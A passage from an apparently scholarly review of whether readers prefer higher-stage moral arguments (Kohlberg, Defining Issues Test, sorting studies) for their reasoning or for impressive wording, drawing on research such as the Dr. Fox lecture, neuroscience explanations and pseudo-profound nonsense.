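This evidence is much weaker against a subtler account, in which people choose questions that sound thoughtful. The question about the epitome of eating is so odd that a reader can reject it without thinking about morality. The same reader might still choose the question about social cooperation because it sounds thoughtful. Outside moral research, some people do rate nonsense as profound when it is more fluent than the eating question.

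Discarding people also limits what the remaining data can show. Throwing out answers chosen for how they sound makes sense when measuring one person's moral judgment. But in a study of why people prefer postconventional items, it removes the people who best fit the surface account. If the researcher then finds that everyone else chooses by meaning, that is partly a result of who was removed.

The original rules also removed mostly young people and weakened the correlations. Rest and colleagues think the correlations weakened because the rules removed so many low-scoring ninth graders that the remaining sample was too uniform.

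One remedy would be to report how all participants responded to the meaningless items before excluding anyone, and to compare those with high and low P scores. Ratings would be better for this comparison than rankings. Each meaningless item ranked in the top four leaves one fewer place for a postconventional item, so rankings would make high scorers look resistant to nonsense even if they weren't.

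### Answering as someone else

Researchers have also told people what kind of answers to give. In 1975 McGeorge asked people to complete the DIT showing either the lowest or the highest level of moral judgment they could. According to Kunka, they could lower their postconventional scores but not raise them. Hau found in *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test* that junior high school students in China also could not raise their scores by pretending to have high principles of justice.

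Rest thought a theory of moral stages should predict exactly this. People can fake a low score because they recognize the reasoning they have outgrown, but they can't fake a high one because they don't see what is better about the stages above their own.

In 1976, Yussen asked people to answer as they imagined an average philosopher would, and their postconventional scores rose. Rest attributed this to the wording of the items. He argued that people associated the more abstract ones with philosophers and chose them without understanding why they were better.

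Kunka objects that Rest gave incompatible explanations for two results. When people in 1973 preferred arguments they couldn't produce, Rest suggested that they had recognized better reasoning. But after McGeorge's subjects failed to raise their scores, Rest said that people can't recognize better reasoning above their own level.

The results from McGeorge and Yussen are more useful together. If Rest was right about the philosophers, people who are looking for postconventional items can recognize them by their wording. But people don't seem to treat that wording as a sign of moral quality. If they did, McGeorge's subjects should have chosen the philosophical-sounding items when trying to give the best moral answers they could, and their scores should have gone up too.

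The same comparison is a problem for a strong version of the recognition account. When McGeorge's subjects tried to choose the best items, they chose no more postconventional ones than usual, even though those items were in front of them. Whatever people can detect about higher-stage reasoning did not help them find more of it. The two studies tested different people, so this comparison is only suggestive.

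### Political content

Emler, Renwick and Malone argued in 1983 that adults who prefer stage 4 items and adults who prefer postconventional ones differ mainly in their politics. On this view, a conservative who tries to give the best moral answer will give a conservative one, which would be another explanation for why McGeorge's subjects failed to raise their scores.

To test this, they had left-wing, moderate and right-wing people complete the DIT twice, once as themselves and once as either an extreme conservative or a radical. When people answered as themselves, the left-wing group had the highest postconventional scores and the right-wing group the highest stage 4 scores. All three groups raised their postconventional scores to the same level when answering as radicals, and lowered them to the same level when answering as conservatives.

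In *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, Markoulis (1989) repeated the exercise in a different political culture with 75 politically active students and graduates, and concluded that Emler and his colleagues were right. *Morality vs. ideology* (2002), a paper on accounting ethics, describes another experiment that supports the idea of political bias in the DIT.

Defenders of the DIT replied that people can imitate a radical without understanding one. Thornton and Thornton argued in 1983 that the right-wing subjects could have identified the postconventional items by their fancy, vague wording or their criticism of the existing social order. Kunka points out that this defence also weakens the case for the test, because if people can score high by following such cues, a high score doesn't show that they understand postconventional reasoning.

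The famine story suggests a way to separate radical politics from postconventional reasoning. One of its items is whether private property is just an institution that lets the rich exploit the poor. This sounds radical, but by Rest and colleagues' definition, a postconventional argument must appeal to some ideal for organizing society, not just reject the system. If there were enough items like this one, people who were only imitating a radical would often choose them, which wouldn't raise their P scores.

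Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999), in *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*, accept that DIT scores correlate with liberal attitudes, usually between .40 and .60, but argue that the two are distinct. In their theory, people who stop deferring to authority and start holding it to account often find liberal positions more appealing, so moral development and political change tend to occur together.

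One study used DIT scores, religious beliefs and self-described political identity to predict opinions on issues such as abortion and free speech among 96 members of two churches, one liberal and one conservative, in the same neighbourhood of Minnesota's Twin Cities. Together, the three measures correlated with these opinions at .79 and predicted them better than any one measure alone. In the DIT2 study, the P score still correlated with such opinions at .40 after the researchers controlled for religious fundamentalism and political identity.

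This shows that the DIT measures something that a person's political label leaves out, though not necessarily moral understanding. These studies measured political identity with a single choice on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, and two people who both choose "3" can disagree about a great deal. The DIT might just measure political attitudes in more detail, which would also let it predict opinions on abortion and free speech better than the label alone.

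Thoma and colleagues (1999), in *What does the DIT measure?*, also accept that political reasoning and moral judgment overlap, but deny that political identity can explain the findings on the DIT. Rest's 1973 experiment gives them some support. Kunka notes that conventional and postconventional reasoners both preferred the postconventional arguments. If conventional reasoners are mostly conservatives who choose arguments by their politics, they should have preferred the conventional ones. However, they could have been responding to the wording.

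### Verbal ability

The psychologist David Lykken wondered in 1991 whether many of the findings on Kohlberg's stages would survive if researchers took verbal intelligence into account. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?*, tried to answer this question with two studies of adolescents in the top 0.5% of intellectual ability. These adolescents scored higher on the DIT than college freshmen four or five years older. Sanders and colleagues concluded that the DIT was just another way of measuring verbal ability.

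Rest and colleagues answered that they had been checking for this since the 1970s, and that Rest's 1979 book cited six studies that controlled for verbal or general ability. In one analysis, DIT scores still correlated with moral comprehension at .51 after controlling for a general ability test. In another, the scores still correlated with libertarian political attitudes at .36. They also complained that Sanders and her colleagues had relied on weak correlations between the DIT and personality traits, which nobody had claimed were strong.

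The remaining correlation of .51 with moral comprehension is good evidence against the claim that the DIT measures only verbal ability. If that claim were true, hardly any correlation should have remained. But the moral comprehension test is also a reading test, and a general ability test may miss some of the reading skill that the comprehension test and the DIT both require.

Even if verbal ability explained most of the differences in DIT scores, we would still not know why able readers prefer postconventional items. A gifted thirteen-year-old might understand an idea about rights that most people grasp only at twenty, or might simply enjoy difficult prose. The meaningless items offer a way to distinguish these explanations. If readers understand what they choose, they should give those items low ratings, and the gifted ones should be especially quick to dismiss them. Readers who enjoy difficult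 prose for its own sake should find the meaningless items at least a little appealing.

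## Sorting studies of how far up people can order arguments

If someone rates both a stage 4 item and a stage 5 item highly on the DIT, the ratings don't show whether they see a difference between the two. To find out, a researcher has to make people put the items in order. Rest tried this in 1973 by asking 47 people to rank statements from all six stages, but the group was small and he got no clear result. Boom and colleagues had 749 people sort statements taken from the final version of Kohlberg's scoring manual.

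### The sorting task

The participants were 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian school students in grades 8 and 10. Each received three sets of nine statements. Each set had one statement for each stage from 1 to 5 and one for each step in between, such as 3/4, which the manual treats as a separate way of reasoning. One set gave reasons why Heinz should not steal the drug, another gave reasons why he should, and the third was about a promise.

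The students sorted each set from "simplistic, LEAST SENSIBLE" to "high-minded, MOST SENSIBLE, wise", whether or not they agreed with what the statements recommended. Boom and colleagues avoided the word "moral" because its Dutch equivalent reminds students of old-fashioned rules. But asking for the most high-minded statement is close to asking which one sounds loftiest, so a student who sorted by tone alone would have followed the instructions fairly well.

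The average statement length was between about 54 and 74 characters, depending on the set. Boom and colleagues scored each statement for sentence complexity and found no significant correlation between complexity and stage. But with only nine statements in a set, a correlation must reach about .67 to be significant, so the higher-stage statements could still have been somewhat more complex.

Content was harder to control. All but two of the 27 statements appealed to the same norm as the rest of their set, but the type of consideration still varied. In the promise set, the three lowest statements all appeal to reward or punishment, and none of the other six does. Boom and colleagues found no systematic effect of these differences, but a student could have put those three at the bottom just by thinking that fear of punishment is a poor reason to keep a promise. It is debatable whether that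 is a flaw in the task, since giving up punishment as a reason is a large part of moving beyond the lowest stages.

Both Russian grades and one of the two Dutch year groups also took a questionnaire that estimates a person's stage. Respondents read answers typical of stages 1 to 4 and pick those close to the answer they would give. A score of 300 corresponds to stage 3. Because respondents choose from given answers rather than producing their own, the score is only a rough guide to their stage.

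### Two ways to score an order

The simpler measure is the correlation between a student's order and Kohlberg's. It is 1 if the orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average over all students shows how well Kohlberg's order fits the group, but not where in the order students make mistakes.

For that, Boom and colleagues gave each stage a number and let a computer adjust the numbers until the average correlation was as high as possible. Stages that people reliably tell apart end up with numbers far apart, and stages that they mix up end up with numbers close together. The paper explains the method with an invented group of 50 people who sort four statements:

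| Statement | Put first (simplest) | Put second | Put third | Put fourth (wisest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 47 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Stage 2 | 2 | 39 | 7 | 2 |
| Stage 3 | 1 | 5 | 24 | 20 |
| Stage 4 | 0 | 5 | 17 | 28 |

The best-fitting numbers are −1.66, .44, .56 and .66, so the gap between stages 1 and 2 is 2.10, while the other two are .12 and .10. The average correlation is .92 with this spacing and about .82 with equal spacing.

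Nearly all of that .92 comes from people's agreement about stage 1, so a high best-fitting correlation doesn't mean that people can order every stage. In the real data, the Russian eighth graders had an average correlation of .39 with Kohlberg's order on the promise set, but the best spacing raised it to .83. For the university students, the older of the two Dutch groups, the figures were .64 and .80. The eighth graders hadn't sorted better, but their best-fitting correlation was higher because they agreed about a few of the lowest statements and the method gave those statements most of the weight.

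### Where the order stopped

The order was clear for the lower stages in every group and then flattened out.

| Group | Students | Average age | Average correlation with Kohlberg's order | Order clear up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian grade 8 | 103 | 14.0 | .34 | Stage 3 |
| Russian grade 10 | 93 | 16.0 | .42 | Stage 3 |
| Dutch, 1999 | 278 | 20.7 | .53 | Stage 4 |
| Dutch, 1998 | 275 | 23.4 | .59 | Stage 4 |

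Above those points, Boom and colleagues found no significant increase. The university students barely distinguished stage 5 from stage 4, and the school students barely distinguished among stages 3 and up. The table slightly overstates how well the eighth graders did, because it combines the three sets, and within any single set their order was clear only up to stage 2.

The flattening came at roughly the stage of the students' own reasoning. Average scores on the questionnaire were 285 for grade 8, 299 for grade 10 and 326 for the Dutch students who took it. When Boom and colleagues regrouped everyone by score, the average correlation was .33 for the 45 students at about stage 2/3, .48 for the 234 at stage 3, and .63 for the 163 at stage 3/4. Students with higher scores also followed the stage order up to higher stages.

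This comparison is partly between countries. The lowest group had an average age of 15 and the highest 23, so the lowest must have been largely Russian and the highest largely Dutch. The Dutch students also saw the statements on a screen in random order, whereas the Russians received paper cards in a fixed order. But nationality and procedure can't fully explain the link between scores and sorting, because it also appeared within single groups. Students with higher scores sorted closer to Kohlberg's order among both the 1998 Dutch students (a correlation of .42) and the eighth graders (.33).

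### Telling advanced arguments apart

Putting an advanced argument above a simple one is much easier than telling a better advanced argument from a worse one. An overall score can hide this difference because nine statements make 36 pairs, and only 6 of those pairs are among the four highest statements. Here is how four imaginary readers would score, with average scores where they guess.

| What the reader does | Correlation with Kohlberg's order | Pairs in the right order, out of 36 | Right among the four highest, out of 6 |
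|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the five lowest correctly and guesses at the rest | .92 | 33 | 3 |
| Orders the five lowest correctly and reverses the four highest | .83 | 30 | 0 |
| Separates the four lowest from the five highest and guesses within each group | .75 | 28 | 3 |
| Reverses the five lowest and orders the four highest correctly | .67 | 26 | 6 |

Only the reader with the lowest correlation can judge between advanced arguments. The reader in the second row looks very competent but gets every pair of advanced arguments wrong. A judge of two capable debaters mostly faces pairs like those in the last column.

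The Dutch students' averages of .53 and .59 are below all four of these figures, so the students must have made many mistakes with the low statements too. Still, they agreed much more about those than about the high ones.

In *A Social Judgment-Involvement Investigation of Moral Development Theory*, Stansell (1979) found a similar result with a different task. He asked American undergraduates to mark statements about three DIT stories as acceptable or objectionable, or to leave them unmarked. Whatever their own stage, the students generally accepted the statements from stages 3, 4, 5 and 6. Most groups accepted statements from their own stage about as often as statements from the next stage up.

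In another part of the study, Stansell had 30 students at stages 3 and 4 rate advice from one stage below their own, one stage above or two stages above, on a scale from 4 to 28. For a story about an escaped prisoner, advice from one stage above scored 6.7 points higher than advice from below, and advice from two stages above scored 5.6 points higher. The two kinds of higher-stage advice did not differ significantly. For the Heinz story, advice from one stage above had no significant advantage. With ten students in each group, Stansell could easily have missed a modest difference, so his results are best read as agreeing with the larger sorting study.

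Both studies also found an exception to people's general preference for higher-stage statements. Stansell's students consistently rejected statements from "stage 4½", a transitional outlook in which a person has given up stage 4 but doesn't yet fully understand stage 5. Kohlberg first mistook this outlook for a return to stage 2, and Stansell thought the students might have done the same. In the sorting study, the 4/5 statements were the only ones that clearly fell below their expected place. Boom and colleagues offer no explanation, and the later manual's stage 4/5 isn't quite the same as the old stage 4½. But an argument can apparently be more advanced by Kohlberg's standards yet look worse to most readers.

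### Orders inferred from DIT ratings

Other researchers have looked for the order of the stages in ordinary DIT ratings, without asking anyone to sort statements from simple to wise. They relied on a model from Davison (1977), in *On a Metric, Unidimensional Unfolding Model for Attitudinal and Developmental Data*. It places people and statements on a single line and assumes that ratings depend on the squared distance between them. If people like nearby statements best, then

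rating = a − b × (person's position − statement's position)²

where a and b are positive constants. With a = 5 and b = 0.5, someone at position 3 gives 5 points to a stage 3 item, 4.5 to a stage 4 item and 3 to a stage 5 item. People who like stage 4 items will therefore tend to like stage 3 and stage 5 items too, so ratings of neighbouring stages correlate strongly and the correlations fade as the stages get further apart. From this pattern, a researcher can work out the order of the stages.

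We could find the left-to-right order of political parties in the same way, by looking at which voters like which parties, even if no voter thought the party furthest to the right was the best. Likewise, the DIT ratings can line up in stage order even if no respondent sees that stage 5 is better than stage 4. The model also implies that people like arguments less the further those arguments are above their own stage, which conflicts with the interview studies in which adolescents liked the highest stage best.

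*Stage structure in objective moral judgments* (Davison, Robbins and Swanson, 1978) tested 160 students from junior high school to graduate school. As expected, the stages fell in order along the main dimension, and the students fell along it in order of age. Stage 2 was the exception, because some students rated its reasons as more important than their position on the dimension predicted.

The oldest group in that sample was unusual. Hofmann, Miller and Epstein (1984), in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, point out that it consisted of 25 seminary students and 15 doctoral students in moral philosophy, who might be sensitive to moral dilemmas because of their vocation and not their age. They repeated the analysis with 234 people in three equal age groups, the oldest of which consisted mostly of graduate students in education. The stages came out at these positions, with stage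 5 divided into two parts as Kohlberg had proposed:

| Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5A | Stage 5B | Stage 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.56 | −0.90 | −0.58 | −0.54 | −3.44 | 3.45 |

Hofmann and colleagues concluded that there was no clear evidence of any particular order, and they questioned whether the DIT measures what it is supposed to. Their conclusion about the order is a little too harsh, because without stage 5B the positions do rise from stage 2 to stage 6, although stages 3, 4 and 5A are very close together.

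A bigger problem is that the line didn't separate graduate students, the oldest group, from young teenagers, the youngest. Their average positions were .02 and .03, so the line may have measured something other than moral development. Ratings of all six stages also correlated positively with one another, which could partly reflect a habit of marking everything as important.

Boom and Molenaar (1989), in *A developmental model of hierarchical stage structure in objective moral judgements*, proposed a model that might explain why the two studies disagreed. In this model, a person's ratings follow the stage order only for stages below their own, and ratings of higher stages show no order. The full order should therefore appear only among people who have reached the highest stage. Seminarians and moral philosophers are probably closer to that stage than education students are. The model also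 fits the second study, where the stages that broke the expected pattern of correlations were 5A, 5B and 6. It doesn't explain why age made no difference in that study.

Boom and Molenaar tested the model on DIT ratings from 180 students aged 14 to 24. The results supported it, but Boom and his later co-authors called the effects weak and noted in 2001 that nobody else had replicated them. This was one reason for the sorting study, in which they asked people about the order directly.

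*Stages of moral judgment development* analyses a much larger sample of 55,319 DIT questionnaires using item response theory, a set of statistical models that can estimate how far along a dimension people usually are before they favour a given kind of item. The stages came out in the expected order, although their difficulty varied from story to story. This makes it hard to argue that the DIT contains no stage order, but an order found across many people doesn't show how well any one of them can tell two advanced arguments apart.

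### How the explanations fare

Fourteen-year-olds told to look for high-minded statements could not sort all nine, which is hard to explain if people simply sort statements by how lofty they sound. The order also leveled off earlier for the younger students. If the problem were that short statements from stages 4 and 5 sound equally lofty, the order should have leveled off at the same point for everyone.

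People could still be sorting the arguments by surface features if they get better at recognizing lofty language with age and schooling. Boom and colleagues did not test their participants' verbal ability, and they cite a correlation of .49 between verbal intelligence and a written test of moral reasoning. There is also one small sign that prestige affected the sorting. Among the eighth graders, a stage 3 statement that appealed to authority and important people did not fit the pattern, and Boom and colleagues suspect that it influenced them unduly.

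Kohlberg's version of the recognition account predicts that people can pick out the next stage up as better. The results here offer little evidence for this, although the measurements are too coarse to rule it out. The Dutch students' average score was about a quarter of the way from stage 3 to stage 4, and they ordered the statements clearly up to stage 4. They may have recognized reasoning slightly above their own, or the questionnaire may have underestimated them because it has no answers above stage 4. Nothing in the results suggests that they could order arguments above stage 4.

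Choosing by elimination fits well, because it requires people only to see what is wrong with the lower stages. The idea that people understand more than they can paraphrase also fits well, if their understanding ends at about the point where the order flattens. Boom and colleagues didn't test comprehension, so their results don't show whether it does. Walker and his colleagues had tested it alongside their paired comparisons of statements, but Boom and colleagues considered the procedure too demanding and hard to replicate. They also thought that using it meant assuming the stage order they wanted to test.

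Students varied widely. On the set about not stealing, the eighth graders' correlations with Kohlberg's order averaged .25, with a standard deviation of .35. If the correlations roughly followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the students had negative ones.

This variation matters most at the top of the scale, where the average is flat. That could be because the students were guessing, or because half of them firmly preferred stage 4 to stage 5 and the other half firmly preferred the reverse. We would expect the second pattern if they were choosing by their politics. Boom and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely rule out a political explanation for the highest stages.

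One could check whether a student who puts stage 5 above stage 4 for the Heinz story also does so for the promise. Boom and colleagues report only that 2 of the 749 students gave the same order in all three sets. That test is far too strict, because nine statements can be ordered in 362,880 ways.

The study also had few, if any, participants who mainly reasoned at stage 5, so it can't show whether such people would put the highest statements in Kohlberg's order. If they would, the flattening reflects the limits of the younger or less developed readers; otherwise, the highest statements may have no order to recognize. The 1978 study of forty seminarians and philosophers comes closest to testing this, but they rated DIT items and did not sort complete arguments.

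## Experiments on impressive text that readers do not understand

The moral studies could not fully separate the effect of good reasoning from that of impressive wording. Other psychologists have tried removing the reasoning. They gave people lectures, explanations and sentences in which empty or irrelevant content was presented impressively, and measured how much people approved of them.

### A lecture about nothing

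In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly introduced an actor as Dr. Fox, a world expert, and had him lecture on game theory and the education of physicians. His delivery was lively and funny, but the content was nonsense. Knight, in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, gives their hypothesis that an impressive enough lecture can leave even experienced students satisfied that they have learned something from meaningless content.

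*Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* lists three audiences with 55 people in all, most of them educators, who rated the lecture favourably. According to David Walker, who uses the experiment as a warning about student ratings, over 90% of them said it had stimulated their thinking, but nobody asked whether they had understood it. A baffling lecture can stimulate people's thinking, so their answer may have been honest. The experiment also had no control group, so we don't know how a sensible lecture would have scored.

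*Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (Kurtz, 2014) describes how Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original film to several groups of students and added control groups. They varied the experiment by dropping the flattering introduction, reversing the wording of the questions, warning students about the habit of agreeing with everything, and showing the film to a class that had studied game theory. The students liked Dr. Fox every time, but when asked, almost all of them said they hadn't learned anything.

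*The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (Peer and Babad, 2014) concluded that the students had enjoyed the lecture without being fooled by it. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, lists this study as the only replication on record and scores it as mixed. The study reproduced the favourable ratings but not the illusion of learning that made the experiment famous.

An earlier follow-up, which Discover describes, varied the content of a lecture as well as its delivery. After watching, 207 students rated the lecture and took a 26-item test. When the delivery was dull, they gave higher ratings to lectures that covered more material, so they could evidently tell a full lecture from a thin one. A seductive delivery nearly removed this difference from their ratings.

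The students also did better on the test after the more seductive lectures, so a student who took liveliness as a sign of a useful lecture would have been partly right.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Deena Weisberg and her colleagues brought the question to written explanations in 2008. As Neuroskeptic, in *Critiquing a Classic*, describes it, they took explanations of common human behaviour and added an impressive but irrelevant sentence about the brain. Here is a made-up example:

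> People forget names more often than faces because names are harder to remember. Brain scans show that this involves the temporal lobe, which plays a role in memory.

The first sentence is circular, and the second doesn't help, since knowing where something happens in the brain doesn't explain why names are harder. Yet people without training in neuroscience found such explanations more satisfying with the extra sentence, while neuroscience experts did not. The extra sentence made bad explanations more satisfying but had little effect on good ones.

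Length could explain part of the appeal of neuroscience. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) tested 322 people and found that they also rated longer explanations as more satisfying. But neuroscience still has an effect when researchers control for length and jargon.

The effect is small, averaging 0.25 standard deviations across 60 experiments with about 13,000 observations. That is enough to move a typical explanation from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Without eight outliers, the average falls to 0.20, and even that may be somewhat too high because small studies that found nothing seem to be missing from the literature.

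The effect also varied by outcome. In experiments where each person saw only one version, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of satisfaction, quality and perceived understanding by 0.28 standard deviations, but agreement with the material by only 0.09. In some experiments, people felt they understood the material better but did no better on objective measures of understanding. This is less reassuring than the Dr. Fox replication, in which students knew they had learned nothing. People may notice that a whole lecture is empty more easily than that one sentence adds nothing to an otherwise sensible paragraph.

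The evidence that pictures of brains persuade readers is weaker than the evidence for text. An influential 2008 paper reported that a brain image made an article's reasoning seem more credible. *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* (Farah and Hook, 2013) found little evidence that such images have any special influence. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reported ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. Together with the original data, these gave an estimated effect of 0.07 points on a four-point scale.

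### A meaningless equation

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested whether mathematics has a similar appeal. Eriksson recruited 200 Americans online who said they had a postgraduate degree. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing in a foraging society and one about former prisoners looking for work. One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence that presented an equation for "sequential effects". The sentence came from a paper on reaction times, and neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

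Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher they rated the abstract with the equation. The last column divides that difference by its standard deviation, which makes it roughly comparable with the neuroscience results.

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −0.07 |
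| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | 0.19 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 0.31 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 0.60 |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 | 0.22 |

Experience with research did not make people less impressed by the equation. Those who had read more than a hundred research reports were impressed at least as much as those who had read between ten and a hundred. Being able to see that the equation was out of place probably made people less impressed, but Eriksson didn't measure anyone's mathematical ability, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

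Nobody appears to have published a replication. The overall effect is about as large as the pooled neuroscience effect, which makes it plausible, but the experiment used only one equation and two abstracts.

The effect, if real, could come from a guess about the researchers rather than from awe. A sociologist who can't follow an equation might reason that people who model their data mathematically tend to be careful researchers. That guess may often be right, but it misled people here because Eriksson had added the equation himself.

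### Sentences that sound profound

The meaningless items in the DIT are so awkward that readers need little insight to reject them. *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) used smoother nonsense from two websites that randomly combined vague buzzwords into grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena."

In the first of four studies, 279 Canadian undergraduates rated ten of these sentences from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The average rating was 2.6, and 27% of the students averaged above 3. Pennycook and colleagues concluded that the students had largely failed to notice that the sentences were meaningless.

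That may be a little harsh. Four of the five options describe a sentence as at least somewhat profound, so a student who ticked boxes at random would have averaged 3. The instructions also asked students to think about what each sentence might mean, which implies that each one means something.

Two later studies mixed the nonsense with motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain." One study also included mundane facts, for example that newborn babies need constant attention.

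| Kind of statement | Average rating, 114 people | Average rating, 232 people |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 2.72 | 2.29 |
| Motivational quotations | 3.05 | 3.13 |
| Mundane facts | 1.44 | Not included |

In both studies, people rated the quotations as more profound than the nonsense. If the differences between each person's average ratings for the two followed a bell curve, about 64% of people in the smaller study and 85% in the larger one rated the quotations higher. So some people separate sense from nonsense well. The nonsense in the smaller study may have been harder to spot, because half of it consisted of vague but real tweets by the wellness author Deepak Chopra.

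Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that the quotations and the nonsense were not closely matched. The quotations use plain words while the nonsense uses New Age vocabulary, so a reader who dislikes that vocabulary would look discerning without having thought about what the statements meant. Some readers also give generous ratings in general. People who rated the nonsense highly tended to rate the quotations highly too, with correlations of .38 and .43, and 22 of the 114 people in the smaller study found even the mundane facts unusually profound.

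There is only weak evidence that careful thinkers are better at telling the quotations from the nonsense. The gap between a person's ratings of the two correlated with their performance on a set of reasoning problems at .23 in the smaller study and .10 in the larger one, and the latter was not significant. The results for verbal intelligence were clearer. People with larger vocabularies rated the nonsense lower in both studies that measured this, with correlations of −.37 and −.30.

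### Long words that backfire

Impressive wording does not always make readers think more highly of a writer. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer replaced ordinary words in essays with longer synonyms. Readers judged the writers of the more complex versions to be less intelligent, whether the original essay was good or bad and regardless of the quality they had expected. A font that was hard to read had the same effect. Oppenheimer attributes these results to readers noticing that a text is hard to read and holding the difficulty against its author.

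Text can sound impressive without being hard to read, so this result does not necessarily contradict the other findings. The nonsense about wholeness is four words long and takes a second to read, and a sentence about the temporal lobe is not much harder. Oppenheimer's long synonyms slowed readers down, and readers could imagine someone making the essays' points more simply.

Oppenheimer's results suggest that the complexity of higher-stage moral statements should make readers think less of them. If readers like these statements for their wording, as the surface account holds, it is probably because the wording sounds noble or learned. Walker, de Vries and Bichard also left this possibility open when they controlled for difficulty.

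### When obscurity passes for depth

In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the French cognitive scientist Dan Sperber tries to explain why readers sometimes admire a text because they can't understand it. He argues that obscurity is normally a flaw, but that readers of intellectual gurus often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". He starts from two habits that usually serve people well: trusting competent sources and interpreting them charitably.

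Suppose a student opens a book by a famous philosopher and can't make sense of a page. If a classmate had written it, she would conclude it was confused. But she has good reason to think the philosopher is intelligent and wouldn't waste her time, so she assumes the page is worth the effort. Plain language would have been easier for everyone, so she supposes the idea is too deep for it, and that a harder page holds a deeper idea. She may then come up with an interesting interpretation herself and credit the philosopher with it.

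If a reader tells her friends that a philosopher's book is brilliant, they have one more reason to trust the philosopher, and their own admiration will persuade others. Each reader relies on the others' judgment, although perhaps none of them understood what they read. Sperber calls this a runaway process of overappreciation.

Strong evidence supports the role of trust in this account. Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, showed meaningless statements to 10,195 people in 24 countries and attributed them at random to a scientist or a spiritual guru. People in every country rated the statements attributed to the scientist as more credible, by an average of 0.70 points on a seven-point scale, although the researchers had predicted no overall difference. The gap was smaller among more religious people,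 shrinking by 0.21 points for each standard deviation of religiosity. At that rate, it would disappear only among people more than three standard deviations above average in religiosity.

All the statements in that experiment were obscure, so it can't show whether obscurity increased the effect of trusting the source. Martin, Summerville and Wickline (2017) examined source credibility and text difficulty in *Persuasion and Pragmatics*. A more credible source produced more favourable attitudes towards messages that people had no strong feelings about, but difficulty had no significant effect. The researchers concluded that their results did not support Sperber's model. One null result doesn't rule out the guru effect, which may need a more revered author than a laboratory can supply. So far there is evidence that people tolerate obscurity in a trusted source, but not that they admire it.

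People often have good reason to defer to a source they don't understand. Hoogeveen and colleagues point out that most people accept that antibiotics can help cure pneumonia because doctors say so. A patient who can't follow the pharmacology can still reasonably believe this, because doctors have treated many people with these drugs, other doctors would notice if the drugs stopped working, and the patient's own doctor has little to gain by lying. Dr. Fox's audience, by contrast, relied on an invented reputation that they had no time to check.

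The patient has grounds for a belief about the drug, but not for an opinion about the quality of the doctor's explanation, which could be muddled or wrong even though the drug works. Someone who thinks "this is beyond me, but the author is probably right" can't express this difference on a rating scale.

### What carries over to moral arguments

Surface features can produce approval, but that doesn't show they produced the preference for higher-stage arguments. In most of the moral studies, people read short statements with no named author, so any prestige had to come from the wording rather than the author's reputation.

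The known effects of wording also look too small to fully explain the preference for higher-stage arguments. A difference of 0.25 standard deviations between two equal-sized sets of texts corresponds to a correlation of about .12 between the added feature and the ratings. In the sorting study by Boom and colleagues, the groups' average correlations with Kohlberg's order were between .34 and .59. The two kinds of correlation are not strictly comparable, and moral statements from different stages differ by more than a single added sentence. Still, to explain the whole preference, wording would have to affect judgments of moral arguments a good deal more than irrelevant neuroscience affects judgments of explanations.

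Findings on verbal ability also count against the surface account. In the studies by Pennycook and colleagues, people with larger vocabularies were less impressed by nonsense. On the DIT, however, the gifted adolescents whom Sanders and colleagues tested favoured postconventional items more than older students did. If the same weakness for lofty language explained both results, verbal ability should have affected both in the same direction. One could reply that able readers have learned to admire a different style, and would be taken in by academic prose but not by New Age tweets. Eriksson's study gives this reply some support, since experienced readers of research were no less impressed by the equation than others were.

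The wording of the question probably matters too. Irrelevant neuroscience raises readers' satisfaction much more than their agreement, and Dr. Fox's students rated him well until they were asked what they had learned. These results suggest that lofty wording should have had an especially strong influence in the sorting study, which asked for the most high-minded statements, but the younger students' order still flattened out early.

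A direct test would vary wording and moral stage separately, as the follow-up to the Dr. Fox lecture did with delivery and content. These invented statements about Heinz are examples of materials it could use.

| | Plain wording | Lofty wording |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 3 | He loves her, and decent people will understand. | Devotion ennobles the deed, and every virtuous heart must honour his intention. |
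| Stage 5 | Laws are there to protect people's rights. This one is letting her die, so he can break it. | Law derives its authority from the rights it secures, and forfeits obedience where it forsakes life. |
| No argument | He took the drug, so the drug is what he took. | The essence of justice transcends the horizon of possession. |

If people recognise better reasoning, they should prefer stage 5 to stage 3 in both columns. If they judge by how impressive the wording sounds, they should prefer the lofty version in every row, and might even rate the line about the horizon of possession above the plain stage 5 argument. The lecture experiment suggests a third possibility, that people rank the plain statements by their reasoning but rate all the lofty ones about the same. They could then recognise a better moral argument, but not when the alternatives sounded just as impressive.

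## Experiments with debate judges who are weaker than the debaters

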